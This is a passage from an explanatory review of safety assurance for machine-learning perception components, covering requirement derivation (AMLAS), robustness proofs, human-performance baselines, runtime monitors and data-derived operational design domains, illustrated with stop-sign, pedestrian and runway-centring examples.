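Salay and Czarnecki suggest partial specifications for a pedestrian detector. Their sufficient condition is that any standing object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected, is a pedestrian. They also give a necessary condition, that a pedestrian must be less than 8 feet tall. These conditions don't settle whether a person in a wheelchair is a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki also propose invariants, which are changes to the input that must not change the output, such as moving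 a pedestrian one pixel to the right or adding snow.

The sufficient condition has what is called a grounding problem. It defines "pedestrian" in terms of "leg" and "torso", which are just as hard to define in pixels. The height limit is more useful because a sensor can measure height.

### Safety requirements for a stop-sign detector

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, turns the safety requirements of a whole system into measurable requirements for a learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the method into six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage contributes to a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe in a particular setting.

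Their worked example is a self-driving car that must obey stop signs.

| Label | Applies to | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SR1 | Detector in the car | It detects any stop sign on the planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres. |
| SR2 | Detector in the car | The chance of reporting a stop sign that isn't there is below 1% in each frame. |
| SR3 | Detector in the car | It places signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. |
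| MLR1 | Learned model | Its mean average precision for stop signs is at least 0.90. |
| MLR2 | Learned model | It meets MLR1 across listed ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. |

The distance in SR1 depends on the car's top speed and its worst-case braking. To set the percentage, engineers might ask how many signs a careful human driver would miss, then work out how many frames the car's decision software needs for each sign. None of this requires a dataset. But the wording is ambiguous. If the 95% is an average over all signs, the detector could meet the requirement and still miss one sign in twenty in every frame it appears in.

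Mean average precision is a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many signs a detector finds, how many false alarms it gives and how well it places its boxes. Translating SR1 into MLR1 can therefore let through a detector that fails SR1. For example, a detector that never finds 10% of signs, but finds the rest without a false alarm, scores 0.90, which is enough to meet MLR1. Paterson and colleagues require developers to justify the threshold, and to validate the translated requirements through expert review or by simulating a system that meets them. A good simulation would include a detector like this one.

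MLR2 covers 1,728 combinations of conditions, but only conditions on its published list, which includes rain and fog but not falling snow.

Paterson and colleagues write that data requirements "may be considered as an encoding" of the requirements for the model. This is close to Banks and Ashmore's view of training data, but in AMLAS the written requirements come first. Developers must then show that the data is relevant, accurate, balanced and complete enough to meet those requirements.

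### Properties that a computer can prove

Some partial specifications are precise enough for a verifier, like the solver that researchers used on the ACAS Xu networks. An engineer supplies a condition P on the inputs and a condition Q on the outputs, and the verifier tries to establish that

$$\forall x\;\; P(x)\Rightarrow Q(f(x))$$

where f is the network.

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, sort the properties into three groups. Domain-specific properties depend on what the inputs mean, like the ACAS Xu rule about distant intruders. Hyper-properties must hold for any input at all. Geometric properties concern inputs close to realistic ones, and the best known is local robustness. A network is robust around a known input x̂ if

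$$\forall x,\;\; \|\hat{x}-x\|\le\epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \|f(\hat{x})-f(x)\|\le\delta$$

For the runway network, ε might allow each pixel's brightness to change by up to 1%, and δ might be 0.05 metres. If the network returns 0.50 metres for a picture, it must return between 0.45 and 0.55 metres for every picture within that brightness limit. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a network can't learn this property from data alone, because the formula covers inputs outside the dataset.

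Robustness doesn't make an answer right. A network that returns a distance of 0 for every picture is perfectly robust. If the true distance in a picture is 2 metres, a proof of robustness shows only that the network makes nearly the same mistake on all neighbouring pictures.

P is also hard to write. Most possible arrays of pixels look like static, and a specification should cover only the images a camera will produce in use. Researchers call this set the data manifold, and Cordeiro and colleagues report that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of it. The usual substitute is a small region around each training input. The specification then has the same gaps as the training set, so the proof doesn't cover wet runways if the developers didn't photograph any.

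### Human performance as the standard

Rain and frost alter a picture far more than the tiny changes that most robustness proofs cover. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) set a wider limit on such changes by testing people. They argue that a change to a picture shouldn't affect the network's decision if it doesn't affect a person's.

Hu and colleagues needed a common scale for different kinds of change. Their measure of visual change, Δᵥ, is 0 if people can't see the change or if it improves the picture, and rises towards 1 as the picture gets worse. They applied eight kinds of change, including frost, blur and noise, to photographs with and without cars. About 2,000 people took part. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, and five people decided whether it showed a car. For each kind of change, the researchers estimated the Δᵥ at which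 people's accuracy fell significantly, which was 0.84 for frost.

This value, written t, goes into the requirement for the network:

$$m(f,\text{changed pictures with }\Delta_v\le t)\;\ge\; m(f,\text{original pictures})$$

Here m is the share of pictures that the network f gets right. A second requirement compares the network's answers before and after the change, so it needs no labels. Its limit for frost is 0.91.

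Hu and colleagues then tested ResNet50, a widely used image network, on noisy pictures. Its accuracy fell by an estimated 0.45 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.61. Passing required 95% confidence that accuracy had not fallen, but the upper confidence limit for the fall was 0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61, or about 1.5 points. They concluded that the network failed. The same figures are compatible with no fall, so it would be more accurate to say that the test did not establish that the network met the requirement. Putting the burden of proof on the network is reasonable for a safety test.

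This standard is useful because it is based on people's eyesight rather than the training set. But it is relative, so a network that recognises only a third of the cars in clear pictures need only recognise a third in frosty ones. The limits also don't carry over to other kinds of picture. On CIFAR-10, which has much smaller images, the limit for frost was 0.61. A team working on runways would need to run its own experiment with its own sample of pictures.

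The choice of test pictures matters too. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) covers the full range of visual change and finds a bigger gap in robustness between people and networks than earlier tests detected, especially for blur.

### Monitors and envelopes

Engineers can also surround a learned component with ordinary programs that limit the harm it can do. Salay and Czarnecki describe several such designs. In one, a car uses a learned pedestrian detector while the detector's confidence is high. When its confidence is low, a simple program takes over and treats every object under 8 feet tall as a pedestrian. The car will brake for some dustbins, but it will rarely fail to brake for a person. However, the program never takes over if the detector is confident and wrong.

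Another design checks each output against a partial specification and puts the system into a safe state after a violation. For the runway network, a monitor might reject any estimate that differs by more than half a metre from the one a tenth of a second earlier, because an aircraft rolling down a runway shouldn't move sideways that fast. This would catch a sudden error but miss a steady one, such as every estimate being 2 metres too far left.

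An envelope limits the action instead of the estimate. It might stop the autopilot from turning the nose wheel sharply at high speed, which would prevent a skid. But an aircraft rolling at 60 metres a second and 2 degrees off course would still travel from the middle of a 45-metre-wide runway to its edge in about 11 seconds.

Slides from NASA present a more pessimistic view. They distinguish functions that engineers could build conventionally, though learning is cheaper or better, from functions whose only specification is a large dataset. According to the slides, monitoring is ineffective for the second group because a monitor would have no specification to enforce. This claim is too sweeping for the runway network, since physics limits how an aircraft can move even if nobody can program the vision by hand. It is more convincing for a pedestrian detector, because no law of physics distinguishes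 a person from a mannequin.

### Arguing for approval without layers of requirements

Accuracy targets, robustness proofs and monitors don't fit easily into the layers of requirements in DO-178C. The Overarching Properties let an applicant argue directly that a product has Intent, Correctness and Innocuity. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019) treats layers of requirements as optional. Applicants who use them must show that each layer is correct, but those who have no low-level requirements don't need to invent any.

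A record of the wanted behaviour, a safety assessment and a record of the foreseeable operating conditions must still exist before the argument can start. The record of wanted behaviour is typically a set of requirements, but Daw and Holloway mention a drone project that used a physical model instead. Labelled pictures could also be part of the record if the applicant can justify them.

Robustness and good performance on unseen inputs are usual goals of machine learning, and Daw and Holloway treat the required level of each as part of Intent. Tests and proofs that the network reaches those levels support Correctness. Innocuity includes an argument that the system stays safe on inputs outside the tested range. For the stop-sign detector, MLR1 and MLR2 would go into the record, test results would support Correctness, and the argument for Innocuity might rely on a monitor.

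An early trial had mixed results. In *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (2023), Paul, Prince and colleagues studied a backup battery that powers an aircraft's data recorder for several minutes after the main supply fails. Two networks estimate the battery's health and charge to reduce maintenance. The team began with conventional requirements and gradually adapted them to the networks' design, including the data. According to Daw and Holloway, the team established Innocuity but could not fully demonstrate Intent and Correctness because of doubts about whether the data was representative.

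Nobody can tell which of a network's weights the requirements call for, but an applicant can still argue for Innocuity from the effects of the network's outputs. If no possible output would compromise the safety assessment, it doesn't matter which weights are unnecessary. The battery system's failures were all minor, which probably made such an argument easier. In the runway system that Paul and colleagues studied in 2026, a failure could be catastrophic. The same argument would work there only if something else reliably caught bad estimates, and a monitor that accepts steady errors wouldn't be enough.

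Delseny and colleagues consider the three properties too abstract to serve as a means of compliance until somebody refines them. Daw and Holloway reply that the abstraction is deliberate, because there is no agreement yet on detailed objectives for new technologies. Applicants have to propose and justify objectives as well as meet them. Holloway also acknowledges that nobody has conclusively shown that the three properties are sufficient for approval.

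### Deriving the operating domain from data

Several of these methods depend on a list of operating conditions, called the operational design domain (ODD), which experts usually write early in a project. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving the ODD from recordings instead. It argues that experts struggle to describe how conditions such as weather and landing speed depend on one another, while recordings already contain these relationships.

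Their method treats each recorded set of conditions as a point, with one coordinate for each quantity, such as altitude or speed. Each point i gives any new set of conditions x an affinity αᵢ(x), which is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The method then combines the affinities:

$$\alpha(x)=1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}\big(1-\alpha_i(x)\big)$$

If two recorded points give affinities of 0.6 and 0.5 and all the others give 0, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Conditions are inside the ODD if their total reaches a threshold. Christensen and colleagues set the threshold using held-out recordings, so that it should exclude no more than a chosen share of similar recordings. If engineers also supply examples of forbidden conditions, the method shrinks the influence of nearby recorded points until those examples fall outside the ODD.

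They tested the method on the collision-avoidance systems VCAS and HCAS, whose ODDs they already knew. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted were inside the known ODD. When they removed a region from the VCAS data, a simple boundary drawn around the remaining points wrongly accepted 54.7% of the test points in the gap. Their method accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% after they gave it examples from the gap.

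But the method also excluded much of the known ODD. Christensen and colleagues had set the threshold to exclude about 10% of conditions like the recorded ones. It excluded 41% of the test conditions inside the known ODD for VCAS and 54% for HCAS, because the recordings had missed large parts of both ODDs. They could discover this only because they had an independent description of the ODD. A team that needed the method for lack of such a description would know about the 10% but not the larger exclusions.

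This makes it circular to use a derived ODD to show that the data is adequate. Suppose the runway team has recorded 1,000 landings, none of them in snow. The derived ODD will exclude snow, and the team will find that its data covers the ODD well. A derived ODD can also include unsafe conditions. If some of the recorded landings took place in fog too thick for the camera, the ODD will include thick fog unless somebody marks those landings as forbidden. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge both limitations, and intend their method to support expert-written ODDs, not replace them.

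Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, defined the operational design domain (ODD) for a version of the aircraft collision avoidance system VCAS from written ranges rather than from data. They divided the ranges for altitude, climb rate and time to closest approach into 192,000 combinations, then removed those that couldn't lead to a collision in the time available and those in which the aircraft were already moving apart. Of the 76,416 combinations left, their 1.97 million rows of existing data covered 2,001, or 2.62%. If they had derived the ODD from the same rows, they would have missed most of that gap.

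A written operational design domain (ODD) can also have gaps that are hard to see. Stefani and colleagues left out the previous advisory to keep the number of combinations manageable, although Julian and Kochenderfer had found that repeated reversals of advice could lead to near-collisions. Stefani and colleagues also stress that they count a combination as covered once a single recorded case falls inside it, whether or not the network gave the right advice.

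A derived ODD is still useful to compare with the experts' ODD. If only the experts' ODD includes snow, the team knows to photograph snowy conditions next.

### A seam in the runway

Suppose the runway team uses all of these methods, and the aircraft then lands in light rain on a runway with faded markings. A dark seam in the asphalt runs 2 metres to the left of the painted centre line. The network measures from the seam instead of the line, so its estimates are off by 2 metres.

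The written requirements are enough to show that the network is wrong. Its estimates should be within half a metre of the true distance, which a surveyor can measure even if nobody on the team thought about seams. If an expert-written ODD includes light rain and faded markings, the team can't claim that the network wasn't meant for such a landing.

The other methods may well miss the error. The network could be robust around this picture and still return almost the same wrong distance for every similar one. The test based on human performance would detect a problem if the network followed the painted line in dry weather and the seam in rain, but not if it followed the seam in both. The monitor would accept the estimates because they are steady. Paul and colleagues' design has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, so the system could compare the estimates from each. But if the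 same network processed all three pictures, it might follow the seam in all of them.

The network's ability to tell paint from a seam still depends on its training pictures, and the evidence that it usually succeeds comes from testing it on other pictures. Developers of a pedestrian detector rely on examples even more, because they may also need labelled pictures to decide what counts as a pedestrian.
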